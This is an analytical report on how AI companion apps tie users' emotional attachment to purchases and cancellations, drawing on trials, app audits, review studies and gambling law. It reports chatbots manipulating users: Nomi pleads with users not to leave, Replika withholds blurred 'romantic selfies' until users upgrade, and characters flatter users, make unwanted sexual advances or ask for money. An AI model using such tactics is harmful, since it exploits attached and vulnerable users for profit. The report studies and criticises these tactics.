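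If the backlash is real, a training signal based on continued chat, like Chai's, would not detect it. When Jessie grabbed people by the arm, some replied with insults such as "weirdo...", and that signal would count those replies as successes.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

The best evidence on longer acquaintance comes from a UK trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal and emotional subjects and others about UK policy. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

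The researchers controlled how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, including displays of emotion, personal disclosures and claims of lived experience. They added the pattern to make the chatbot warmer or subtracted it to make it colder, using five settings from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (extremely warm). Participants find a change inside the model much harder to override than a written instruction, which they can argue the chatbot out of.

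Warmth increased separation distress, which the team measured as people's sadness when conversations ended. Users of the warm versions scored six points higher on a 100-point scale than users of the cold ones. Separation distress grew over the month for every version, slightly faster for the warm ones. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

Meanwhile, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot over time. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting, which researchers also see in some addictions. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used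 a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

A company that sells subscriptions could profit from that pattern, since a customer who enjoys the product less but dreads losing it may still renew. But the trial did not measure purchases. Its design also all but excluded the most serious forms of dependence, because it recruited from the general population and limited sessions to ten minutes. Even so, a month of using the warm chatbot produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

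At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye rather than skip the farewell. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which suggests more than politeness, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the long or short study. People who said goodbye also reported far more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points against 36). On average, saying goodbye was about as common among users of the cold chatbots as among users of the warm ones, so a friendly manner can't be the whole explanation.

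Warmth had its strongest effects at a moderate setting, halfway between neutral and the warmest. The warmest version was less engaging and produced less attachment. Similarly, in the farewell experiments, the most desperate plea did the least to keep people and greatly increased their intention to quit. A company that wants attached users would do better with a character that is fond of them than with one that desperately needs them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to the setting with the greatest effect.

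The trial shows that attachment can grow within weeks, but its chatbots didn't beg anyone to stay. The farewell experiments tested begging only on people who had no history with the chatbot. To test De Freitas's first prediction, researchers would need a chatbot to plead with people who had talked to it for a month.

### Grief at Replika

Users' reactions to a sudden change in Replika's characters in early 2023 give some idea of how strong longer attachments can be. On February 3, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide. Characters that had flirted and "sexted" with their users now answered, "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention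 hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February 1 restore their old characters.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 after the update. Much of that increase came from more posting overall, but the share of posts that were negative also rose by 11 percentage points and stayed high for nearly a month. The share did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

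Customer anger could explain part of this. Erotic roleplay was a subscription feature, and people who had paid up to $299.99 for lifetime access had lost something they bought. Software that sorted the posts by emotion counted 43 sad posts a day and 30 angry ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The posts alone are not enough to tell grief from a consumer complaint.

Better evidence of grief comes from a survey in which researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist, including their Replika, their favourite app and their pet. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose Replika as to lose the app. But they expected to mourn Replika more than any of the other products, though less than a pet. Out of 100, the average mourning score was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. In another survey, 101 users rated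 their Replika as closer and more supportive than a close friend, but less so than a close family member. Both groups came from Replika's online communities, so they were probably more devoted than the average user.

De Freitas's 2026 paper also compares Replika users with ChatGPT users, who complained too when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Replika users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. In both cases, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express distress and a longing for the old version, which the loss of a feature alone wouldn't easily explain.

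Similar reactions have followed changes elsewhere. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists 30 shutdowns and other disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. According to a summary of the results in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose immediately afterwards. The list overstates how often changes hurt people, because the researchers generally included a change only if they could document a negative reaction. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* notes that the evidence has not established emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

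The Replika users were grieving for a character that had acted as if it desired them and then stopped. This suggests its expressed wants were part of what they valued, though the study can't separate those from the sex or the character's familiar personality. Their grief also shows that losing a companion can hurt even when the character makes no plea.

A user who stops paying can also lose the character. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* lists running out of money for subscription fees among the ways a relationship with a chatbot can end. A user who dreads that loss has a reason to keep paying even if the character never mentions money.

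## How apps tie those feelings to a purchase or a cancellation

Years before companion apps became popular, cartoon characters in children's apps looked hurt when users didn't buy things. *Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (Meyer, Adkins and colleagues, 2019) examined 135 apps for children aged five and under. Of these, 39 came from a project that tracked which apps families used, and 96 were among the most downloaded apps in Google Play's "5 and Under" category. The researchers played each app and recorded the advertising they saw.

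The researchers found advertising in 129 apps (95%), though they counted the mere presence of a toy or television character as advertising. In-app purchases appeared in 40 apps (30%), and familiar characters promoted many of them. In a dressing-up game, Barbie encouraged children to use dresses and shoes they would first have to buy. In some apps, a character looked disappointed when the child didn't choose a locked item. One character started crying if the child didn't tap on a purchase, according to PBS's *Advertising in Kids Apps*, in which a member of the team recalls the study. The team did not report how many apps had disappointed or crying characters.

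In Strawberry Shortcake's baking game, a character praised locked tools over free ones. A researcher bought some to compare and found that the free wooden knife took many strokes to cut a cake, while the paid metal knife cut it in one quick swipe. After a few levels, children had to buy something to make the desserts that the character's friends had ordered. If a child made the wrong dessert instead, the character presented this as a friend going without, saying, "we didn't fill this order, so this dessert can be just for you".

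Meyer and colleagues called this a misuse of children's trust in familiar characters. They compared it to "host selling", in which a children's television character advertises to the programme's own audience. US regulators have long banned that practice on television, but the ban doesn't cover apps.

On October 30, 2018, as the study came out, 22 advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate apps for preschoolers. Fairplay's *Advocates ask FTC to investigate apps which manipulate kids* (2018) sets out their argument that calling an app "free" was deceptive if children had to buy things to play it, and that using cartoon characters to manipulate children into buying was illegal. In one example, a Disney game showed a glowing cake for children to tap. Children who tapped it were asked to "protect Anna's cake" by paying $3.99. The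 appeal relies on concern for a character, which a game can evoke without showing anyone crying.

A later study, *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues, 2022), counted such appeals. It recorded which apps 160 children aged three to five used most on their own devices, and trained coders played each of the resulting 133 apps for 10 to 15 minutes. In 25 apps (18.8%), characters or narrators pressed the child to make a purchase. In *Kick the Buddy*, for instance, the buddy told players on the store page, "Don't just stand there, buy something!" *Todo Math* showed a character with a large tear in its eye while asking the child to sign up for a free trial of the paid version.

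Those 25 apps reached 106 of the children (66.3%), while the 61 apps that used sparkles, banners and other visual lures to sell things reached only 69. Character pressure probably reached more children because a few very popular apps used it. YouTube Kids, where characters in videos promoted their own branded products, may be one of them, so some of the 106 children may never have seen a character cry. The coders recorded only whether an app contained each kind of pressure, so the study can't show whether the pressure led any family to spend money.

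Characters pressed children to keep playing in 33 apps and to make a purchase in 25. Companion apps have adopted both tactics, but their adult customers can pay without asking a parent and usually know when a company is trying to sell them something.

### Five companion apps, from first launch to cancellation

The most detailed evidence on companion apps comes from the Dublin study. Rauh and colleagues started from a list of more than 130 apps and kept those that focus on simulating a relationship and let users customize the character. They then chose the five with the most users, which were Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher played the user, on a factory-reset phone, and followed a script in three rounds:

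1. Open the app for the first time, create an account and make one character.
2. Explore everything available without paying, including chat, memory, images, settings and any shop.
3. Buy a small amount of in-app currency and then a subscription, try the features it unlocks, and follow the steps to cancel.

The researcher also stopped using each app for 4 hours and for 25 hours, to see what notifications it sent and how the character greeted a returning user.

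The whole team annotated the first round, partly as training. For the other two rounds, two people annotated each app independently and then met to compare notes. They aimed to catch as many patterns as possible and recorded any disagreements that remained.

The team divided dark patterns into two main types, with an open category for any others. Information patterns mislead users or hide something they need to know, while choice patterns restrict users' options or make one option far more prominent than another. Annotators counted human-like features separately. Of the 171 they found, 61 presented the character as having internal states such as emotions, desires or hunger.

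| App | Information patterns | Choice patterns | Other dark patterns | Human-like features | Of these, internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 | 8 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 | 9 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 | 14 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 | 23 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 | 61 |

Replika has the highest counts in the table for information patterns, choice patterns and internal states. Five apps are too few to show whether apps with more emotional characters also push spending harder, and the counts may partly reflect an app's size, since annotators have more to record when there are more screens.

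Rauh and colleagues don't report how often a dark pattern and a display of feeling occurred together. A character that says it is hungry is counted in the last column whether or not the app sells food. The study therefore doesn't measure how often apps use emotional pressure to make money, and the evidence for this practice consists of individual examples.

The study also covers only a new user's experience. The researcher kept customization to a minimum and sent few messages, so the recordings can't show how a character sells to someone it has talked to for a year. The findings describe the apps as they were in November 2025.

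### Hard selling with and without the character

A companion app can sell aggressively without using the character. A list by Joshi and colleagues is useful for telling such tactics apart from those that do use the character. They collected dark patterns from earlier research on games, web shops and other technology, and selected 37 that could apply to chatbots. Seven entries in their summary table concern monetization.

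Their report catalogues possible patterns but does not measure how common they are. Some examples come from published reports and others from the team's own conversations with chatbots, which might go differently for another user. Press coverage was less careful. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* introduced the report as research on how chatbots prey on people's emotions "to keep people paying".

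The table below uses the seven entries to sort examples from Joshi and colleagues and Rauh and colleagues. The middle column lists tactics that a game or a web shop could use just as well.

| Sales tactic | Example that doesn't need the character | Example that uses the character or the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured selling | Replika's recurring "Unlock Replika Pro" banner | Replika's character standing behind the subscription offer |
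| Fake social proof | An ad in Paradot offering users money for convincing testimonials | Replika's message that "millions have already met their AI soulmates" |
| Weakened free version, or teasers | ChatGPT's count of remaining replies from its better model | Paradot's locked memories |
| Bait and switch | Paid features that look usable in HiWaifu and Nomi | Replika's blurred "romantic selfies" |
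| Sneaky purchases and disguised ads | ChatGPT product recommendations with no clear basis | None given |
| Preventing price comparison | Vague subscription benefits in Replika and Nomi | None given |
| Payment to avoid a loss | None observed | None observed |

The right-hand column also includes examples that aren't monetized emotional pressure, which requires the character to express a want or a feeling. Replika's "soulmates" message, for example, is a claim by the company, which uses the prospect of a relationship to attract customers, as a dating site might. Smaller text beside it says that 10 million people have joined, but not how many of them found a soulmate.

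Most of the selling that Rauh and colleagues describe is ordinary. Of the 100 choice patterns, 53 presented options unequally, usually with a large button for subscribing and a small one for declining. Linky, which also sells random card draws, put its daily gift of free currency on the subscription screen, so that anyone collecting it would see the offers again. In its payment terms, HiWaifu told subscribers that they would "help...improve the AI language models", which left it unclear what happened to the conversations of people who didn't subscribe.

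Paradot's higher prices for white skin tones also count as ordinary selling. The user pays to change how the character looks, but nothing in the study suggests that the character asks for the change or reacts to it. The pricing is racist, as the researchers point out, and that is a good reason to object to it, but it isn't evidence that the app uses a character's feelings to sell.

Ordinary hard selling may still work better in an app where the user has formed an attachment, because someone who is fond of a character has more reason to put up with a confusing price list. A clear price list would fix the confusion whatever the character says, but it would not stop the character from looking sad when the user declines to pay.

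### Characters beside the till

The character in the background of Replika's subscription screens can affect a sale without saying anything. A user who closes the screen is turning down an offer in front of someone they may think of as a friend or partner, much as the children in Meyer's study passed over locked items while a cartoon character watched. Replika's character, however, was not reported to look disappointed. Rauh and colleagues cite the placement as a subtle use of human-like design to make money, but they didn't test whether people subscribe more often when the character is there. A company might also show its main character on a sales page simply because that character is the product.

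Joshi and colleagues recommend that chatbots avoid emotional language and references to the user's bond with the chatbot when they promote an upgrade, a renewal or a purchase. This would rule out a character that pleads for a subscription. It is less clear whether it would rule out a picture of a character in the background, which contains no language but arguably frames the purchase as part of the relationship.

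Virtual gifts link feelings to spending more directly. Replika and Paradot have shops where users can buy clothes and other appearance changes for their character, and Replika's also sells furniture for the character's room. HiWaifu's shop mostly sells decorations for the chat screen, such as speech bubbles and picture frames, while Nomi and Linky had nothing like a shop for such items.

Hiniker and colleagues explain how a company could profit from these gifts. Under the heading "soliciting care", they describe chatbots that ask users to look after them. The character expresses a need, the user feels some empathy, and a shop offers clothes, homes or presents that seem to meet the need. In the chat logs they studied, chatbots asked users to do chores to earn money for the chatbot and to change schools to be closer to it.

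Those requests are disturbing, but they don't show an app linking a character's wants to something it sells. Neither Hiniker and colleagues nor Rauh and colleagues give an example of a character asking for a particular item that its own app sells. A language model can generate requests for money because people in stories make them, without any connection to a shop. The connection would be much clearer if a character said it was cold on the day the app put winter coats on sale.

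Replika gives users in-app currency for logging in every day, which they can spend on clothes or furniture. A user who wants to please the character can therefore get it a gift by logging in every day for a week instead of paying. Those visits still benefit the company, but a character's delight at a new coat doesn't always mean the user paid for it.

### Is a thank-you message manipulative?

The Dublin annotators disagreed about few of the patterns, so their dispute over a character's message of thanks for a purchase was unusual. They had 4 disagreements over the 87 information patterns, 8 over the 100 choice patterns and 11 over the 89 patterns in the open category. Many concerned degree, such as how intrusive an ad must be before it becomes manipulative. Rauh and colleagues put the thank-you message in a different group of disagreements, about whether that kind of thing could be a dark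 pattern at all.

The message doesn't fit the team's definition of a dark pattern very well, because the character says thank you after the user has already decided and paid. Shop assistants also thank their customers, and few people feel manipulated by it.

The character's happy reaction is arguably also part of what the user paid for. Someone who buys a coat for a character probably wants the character to like it, and the product would be worse if the character were indifferent.

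If the character is delighted by every gift, the user learns that spending reliably makes it happy, so its thanks for one gift helps sell the next. A shop assistant's thanks has less of this effect because the customer doesn't have a continuing personal relationship with the assistant.

Whether the message is manipulative should depend on how the character behaves the rest of the time. If it is equally warm to users who never buy anything, its thanks are probably harmless. If it becomes affectionate after purchases and distant between them, the company is selling affection, and the user may not realize it. The Dublin study can't distinguish these cases because it followed one purchasing user per app and no users who didn't buy. A message that thanks the user and then mentions the matching gloves would be easier to judge.

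### Locked memories, levels and pictures

In games, a teaser gives players part of something for free and then asks them to pay for the rest. Paradot does this with the relationship. The app told the researcher that it was creating memories, but when the researcher tapped to see them, a pitch to upgrade appeared instead.

Paradot first told the user that something personal existed and revealed the price only after the user had tried to look at it. A price list with the entry "memory viewer: subscribers only" would have let the user decide beforehand whether they cared. Rauh and colleagues found this kind of delay in revealing the price in all five apps, mostly for less personal features. Paradot withheld a record of the user's own conversations, which a user might reasonably feel they already owned.

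The app used the user's interest in the relationship. This is not monetized emotional pressure in the strict sense, because no character expressed sadness about the locked memories, at least in the published description. It would have been emotional pressure if the character had said how much it wanted to share them. Paradot comes closer to selling feelings when it describes a paying user's companion as "smarter, more emotionally aware". A free user could take this to mean that their own companion understands them less than a paid one would.

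Linky, Paradot and Replika also measure the relationship in levels. Certain actions count towards new levels, which unlock features such as greater "intimacy". In Paradot, users earn "relationship points" that raise their level with a character, though the level sometimes rose suddenly and without explanation.

Rauh and colleagues argue that the levels ultimately exist to make money. They may be right, but the link their paper documents is indirect, and it doesn't describe a level that users can reach only by paying. Levels reward people for using the app, and heavier users see more offers. HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky encourage use by giving currency to users who try particular features, which makes them more likely to discover the paid ones. The annotators disagreed about whether locking features behind a level is manipulative, and many ordinary games do it.

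Replika's blurred pictures are a clearer case, because the character took part in the sale. According to a complaint against the company, cited by Joshi and colleagues, Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user couldn't open without upgrading. The character then said, "No worries! Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together".

That example includes most of what the others lack. The character offered something intimate, the app withheld it, and the character expressed a hope that payment would fulfil. The word "together" also makes the subscription sound like a joint plan, although only the user would pay. The example comes from campaigners who were trying to persuade a regulator to act, so they had good reason to choose the worst conversation they could find. A single conversation also can't show whether someone at the company wrote the line or the model generated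 it after the user reached a paywall.

### Complaints about sexual messages and upgrades

Reviews by Replika users suggest that the blurred pictures were not an isolated case. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied complaints that Replika had made unwanted sexual advances. They began with 154,315 English-language reviews from the US version of Google's app store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023, and narrowed them down in stages:

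1. They removed 51,730 reviews that were very short or fairly long.
2. They used software to pick out the negative ones, which left 35,105.
3. They had GPT-3.5 look for complaints of sexual harassment, and it flagged 1,040.
4. They read those reviews themselves, rejected 240 as false alarms, and kept 800.

In 93 of the 800 reviews (11.6%), users complained that the app had used affection or sexual content to entice them into buying the premium version, which the researchers called a "seductive marketing scheme". In another 106 reviews (13.2%), users complained about unwanted photo exchanges, in which the chatbot sent inappropriate pictures or asked for them.

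Replika offered erotic roleplay to paying subscribers until it removed the feature in February 2023, so a flirtatious message to a free user could serve as a sample of the paid product. People who had come for friendship also received these messages, and some experienced them as harassment.

The 11.6% is a share of harassment complaints, so it doesn't measure what share of users received such a message. The 93 complaints make up about 1 in 1,700 of all the reviews collected. That figure is just as hard to interpret, since most people never write a review and most reviews concern something else.

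Some of the study's choices probably made the count too low. The length limit excluded the more detailed reviews, which might have best described how the paywall followed the message. The researchers also checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged, so any complaint it missed was not counted. On a test set of 500 reviews, its labels agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of two human annotators.

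A larger problem is that complaints come from people on whom the tactic failed. Reviews can establish that users noticed a sales tactic and disliked it, but they are a poor way to find cases in which it worked. A user who enjoyed the flirtation, subscribed and was satisfied had no reason to complain. Someone who subscribed because the character seemed lonely might not complain either, and a search for reviews about sexual harassment would have missed them if they had.

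Reviewers also can't see how the app works internally. Someone who receives a sexual message followed by an upgrade screen will naturally assume that the company planned the sequence. It might have, or the model might flirt with everyone and the app might show the upgrade screen whenever a conversation becomes explicit. The user's experience is the same either way, but the difference matters to a regulator trying to establish intent, and Namvarpour and colleagues had only users' accounts.

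A search of reviews by Rauh and colleagues, the Dublin team, points to a similar blind spot. They collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps they studied. For each app and type of behaviour, they read the 20 reviews whose wording was closest to a description of that behaviour. Human-like behaviour came up in an average of 5.5 favourable reviews per app, compared with 3.2 negative ones. Users complained more readily about prices, missing features and crashes. They can enjoy a character that helps to sell a subscription and still resent the hidden price. One Replika user objected that the subscription cost too much and that "you don't even get to see what's available".

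### Telling the character about a cancellation

When the Dublin researchers told each character that they were leaving, the replies differed a good deal.

| App | Reply to the announcement |
|---|---|
| Nomi | Pleaded, "Wait, please don't go!", and said it would miss the user deeply |
| Replika | Expressed concern and asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" |
| Linky | Expressed concern and asked, "Why would you do that?" |
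| HiWaifu | Sent a slightly guilt-inducing message in which the character walked away |
| Paradot | Sent a picture of the character with a blank expression and no text |

Only Nomi's reply contains an unmistakable plea to stay. Replika's is more interesting as sales talk. The researcher had mentioned a subscription, but the character asked about "our chats", so a person who wants to stop a monthly payment has to explain why they are ending a relationship. Linky also asks the user to justify the decision, but without treating it as the end of a relationship.

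Paradot's picture of a blank face may not have been a reply to the user's message. The researchers thought it was odd and described it as unrelated. A user who already felt guilty might read disappointment into it, but that would be a guess, since the app may have produced the picture at random.

These are single messages, and the same character might answer differently the next day. The researchers also announced that they would both unsubscribe and delete the app, so the characters could have been reacting to the loss of the user's company. De Freitas and colleagues found emotional replies to ordinary goodbyes too, when no subscription was at stake. To isolate the effect of money, a tester could tell one character, "I'm cancelling my subscription but I'll keep chatting on the free version", and tell another only that they were leaving. A character that is upset only by the departure is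 trying to keep the user's company, but that excuse is harder to make for one that is also upset by the cancellation.

Subscribers can also cancel without telling the character, so the emotional reply affects only those who choose to mention their plans. These are probably people who feel they owe the character an explanation. They may be a small minority of cancelling customers, but they are also likely to be the most attached and therefore the easiest to dissuade.

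Other users who want to cancel face ordinary obstacles. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu didn't give clear information about how to unsubscribe. Nomi is not on that list, although its character pleaded hardest. A regulator would have to check both the cancellation instructions and the characters' messages, because checking only the instructions would have meant overlooking Nomi, and reading only the messages might have meant passing HiWaifu.

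Flattery can also tempt users to renew. In a discussion of excessive praise, Hiniker and colleagues include a message from their study of teenagers and young adults in which a user complained that ChatGPT's charm was tempting them to subscribe again. The user had noticed the flattery but was apparently still tempted. Nothing in the message suggests that the chatbot had expressed sadness or asked for money.

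The harshest tactic in the catalogue by Joshi and colleagues is to make people pay to avoid losing something they already have. Games do this by putting a player's progress at risk. A companion app could threaten to erase the character's memories, its personality or the conversation history unless the user upgraded. As of May 2026, the team had found no chatbot that did this, but they considered the danger realistic because of how some users reacted when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. One user called the retirement "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond".

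Hiniker and colleagues report that users described chatbots that drew them into arguments before a paywall appeared. Someone who pays at that point is paying for the chance to make up and return the relationship to normal, rather than for a new feature or a present. The paper reports no explicit threat, and a limit on free messages affects cheerful conversations too. But a user who runs out of free messages in the middle of a quarrel has a more urgent reason to pay than one who runs out while discussing a film.

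## Random rewards, in-app currency and gambling law

Someone who buys a coat for a Replika character knows what they will get. Linky also lets users spend in-app currency on random draws of cards of varying rarity, and its game centre includes slot-machine games. Gambling law can apply to a companion app when it includes elements of chance, although it has little to do with most of what these apps sell.

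Linky borrowed the draws from video games. A loot box is a paid item whose contents depend on chance, and gacha is the form in which users draw characters or cards of varying rarity. *Needs, Passions and Loot Boxes* (2023) compares the feature to a slot machine, partly because both reward players intermittently, so a player never knows which attempt will win. By 2020, about 60% of the top-grossing mobile games had loot boxes, according to research cited in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025). S&P estimated that games companies earned about $23 billion in a year from chance-based sales, according to The Next Web's *Europe is coming for loot boxes, and the games industry is bracing*.

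### What a draw costs

Suppose a draw costs $2 and has a 1% chance of producing the card a user wants. Getting the card takes 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 draws on average, or $200. But a user who makes 100 draws still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not getting it.

| Draws | Money spent | Buyers who still lack the card |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 | 61% |
| 100 | $200 | 37% |
| 200 | $400 | 13% |
| 300 | $600 | 5% |

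Half of buyers get the card within 69 draws, at a cost of up to $138. The average cost is higher because a few unlucky buyers spend far more. Earlier failures don't improve the odds, so someone who has already missed 100 times can still expect to spend another $200.

Many gacha games limit this risk with a guarantee. *Gacha Game* (2022), an economic analysis of the pricing, calls it worst-case insurance. If the hundredth draw in the example always produces the card, nobody pays more than $200 and the average cost falls to about $127, though 37% of buyers still reach the last draw. The guarantee also gives people a sound reason to keep drawing. After 80 misses, a buyer will spend only $36 more on average to get the card, compared with $127 for a newcomer.

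Collecting a set costs more than it first appears to. If a set has ten cards, all equally likely, a user needs about 6.5 draws on average to get the first five and almost 23 more to get the rest, because most later draws produce duplicates. Japanese mobile games once offered a grand prize for completing such a set, a format called "kompu gacha". Japan declared it illegal in 2012, according to press reports cited in *Playing to Pay* (2025), a study of Korean mobile games.

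Companies can publish accurate odds and still mislead people. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries* gives the example of *Apex Legends*, a shooting game whose packs have a 24.8% chance of containing at least one item that is "epic or better". That figure includes the 7.4% chance of a "legendary" item, so the best item in a pack is epic 17.4% of the time. None of these figures is the chance of getting a particular item. Streamers add to the confusion by publishing highlight reels of their best wins.

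### How coins hide the price

In-app currency adds a second calculation. In an invented example, a draw costs 160 coins and the app sells coins only in packs of 500 for $5. A user who wants one draw has to spend $5, which buys enough coins for three draws and leaves 20, too few for another. A second pack covers three more draws and brings the leftover to 40. The user has to buy eight packs, for $40, to use up every coin.

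According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission also worries that in-game currency and random rewards may encourage excessive spending when people don't fully understand the real cost. A user deciding on a draw has to work out what one draw costs in money and how many draws they are likely to need.

Some apps give free coins for daily visits, which makes the cost of a draw harder to work out when a user pays with, say, 100 free coins and 60 bought ones. A company can also point to the free coins and say that nobody has to pay.

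### Random rewards in companion apps

Linky is the clearest example of gambling-like design among the five apps in the Dublin study. Rauh and colleagues call its card draws "explicit gambling mechanisms", which describes the design and is not a legal finding. They describe no similar draws in the other four apps.

Talkie, MiniMax's companion app, has also let users draw collectible cards of its characters. There seems to be no published audit of the odds or prices, so it is hard to say how much users spend on the cards.

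Generated pictures are a less obvious kind of random purchase. Several companion apps let users spend currency on an image of the character, and the same request can produce a good likeness one time and a badly formed hand the next. A user who keeps paying for another attempt is much like someone paying to draw random cards. The company could reply that it supplied what the user asked for, and that the variation is a defect of the model rather than a prize system. This argument is fair if the company is trying to make the pictures more reliable, but would be less convincing if it labelled some results "rare".

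### Who spends on loot boxes

The best-known study is *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018), in which David Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed 7,422 gamers. People with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. This link accounted for about 5% of the variation in the data, compared with 0.4% for spending on other in-game purchases. The contrast matters for companion apps because it suggests that problem gambling is tied much more closely to the random draw than to buying virtual goods in general.

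Two later meta-analyses found the same association between loot box spending and problem gambling. Garea and colleagues put the correlation at 0.26 in 2021, and Spicer and colleagues put it at 0.27 in 2022. These correlations are small to moderate. Squaring them shows that each measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other, so plenty of people who buy loot boxes have no gambling problem.

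Researchers disagree about why loot box spending and problem gambling are linked. Loot boxes could teach people to gamble, people who already gamble too much could be drawn to loot boxes, or a trait such as impulsiveness could lead to both. Brooks and Clark followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to start gambling. This order fits the first explanation, but impulsive people might take up loot boxes first because these are easier to reach than a casino. The British government concluded in 2022 that the evidence showed an association with gambling harm but had not established a causal relationship.

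Companies that sell loot boxes profit from problem gamblers. In *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes* (2021), a report for the British charity GambleAware, Close and Lloyd estimated that the top 5% of buyers generate about half of loot box revenue, and that nearly a third of that top 5% are problem gamblers. A related analysis found little sign that the biggest spenders were simply richer. The exact shares are uncertain because the surveys relied on self-reported spending, and gamers who volunteer for a survey about loot boxes may not be typical.

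None of this research shows how users behave when the prize is a picture of a companion they love. Gacha games already give their characters voices and histories so that players will want them, but loot box surveys have mostly measured gambling problems and spending, not attachment to characters. A companion app could test the effect of attachment by offering users either a card of the character they have talked to for months or a card of an unfamiliar character, at the same odds and price. If users paid for many more draws to get the familiar character, attachment would be adding to the appeal of the random draw.

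### Stake, chance and prize

Gambling laws usually apply when a player stakes something of value, chance affects the result, and the player can win a prize. A draw bought with paid currency plainly involves a stake and chance, so countries mostly disagree about whether the item drawn counts as a prize. A card that exists only inside an app, for example, may be worth a great deal to its owner but nothing to anyone else.

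Under Britain's Gambling Act 2005, a prize has to be money or something worth money. The government decided in 2022 that loot boxes do not meet the Act's definition of gambling. Belgian law covers a gain of any kind. In 2018, Belgium's gaming regulator examined several games and concluded that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling without a licence, even if players couldn't sell what they won.

Belgium's strict position proved hard to enforce. In *Breaking Ban*, the legal researcher Leon Xiao reports that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold random rewards in 2022. A small companion app from abroad would probably attract even less attention from a gaming regulator than a hit game.

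The Dutch gambling regulator imposed a €10 million penalty on Electronic Arts over packs of random football players in its *FIFA* games. The country's highest administrative court overturned the penalty in March 2022, reasoning that people opened the packs as part of a larger game of skill, so the packs weren't a separate game of chance. *Gacha Game* notes that the Dutch government has since proposed a complete ban on loot boxes.

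The Dutch reasoning would be awkward to apply to Linky. In a football game, players use the cards in matches that a skilled player can win. A companion app is mainly conversation, and its card draws don't clearly belong to any game of skill. The company might argue that the draws are part of a relationship simulation, but a court would have to stretch the Dutch decision a long way to accept this.

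*How Does US Consumer Protection Law Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes* (Hoppe, 2026) points out that no US federal or state statute expressly classes loot boxes as gambling. Courts must therefore apply older definitions, which differ from state to state. In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a casino app's virtual chips were a "thing of value" under Washington State law, even though they had no official cash value, because players needed them to keep playing. That reasoning could cover slot machines in a companion app if they take bought coins and pay out more coins. It applies less well to cards, which don't buy another turn. Courts applying other states' laws have also rejected similar claims.

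Publishers still face penalties for loot boxes classified as gambling. GameZone's *Lootboxen sind Glücksspiel, und deshalb muss Blizzard zahlen* (2026) reported in June that Blizzard had to pay a heavy fine because loot boxes in games such as *Overwatch* and *Hearthstone* amounted to gambling for minors.

### The Genshin Impact settlement

The US Federal Trade Commission has instead used consumer and privacy law. On January 17, 2025, it approved a complaint against Cognosphere, also known as HoYoverse, and a settlement with the company. Cognosphere operates *Genshin Impact*, a free fantasy game in which players can pay for a chance to win new heroes. *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the dispute within the agency. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, supported two of the five counts and opposed three.

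| Count | What the FTC alleged | Ferguson's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cognosphere collected data from children under 13 without telling parents or getting their consent | Supported |
| 2 | It misled players about the odds of winning | Supported |
| 3 | Its currency system misled players about the real cost | Opposed |
| 4 | Offering that currency system to children and teenagers was unfair | Opposed |
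| 5 | Marketing loot boxes to children and teenagers was unfair | Opposed |

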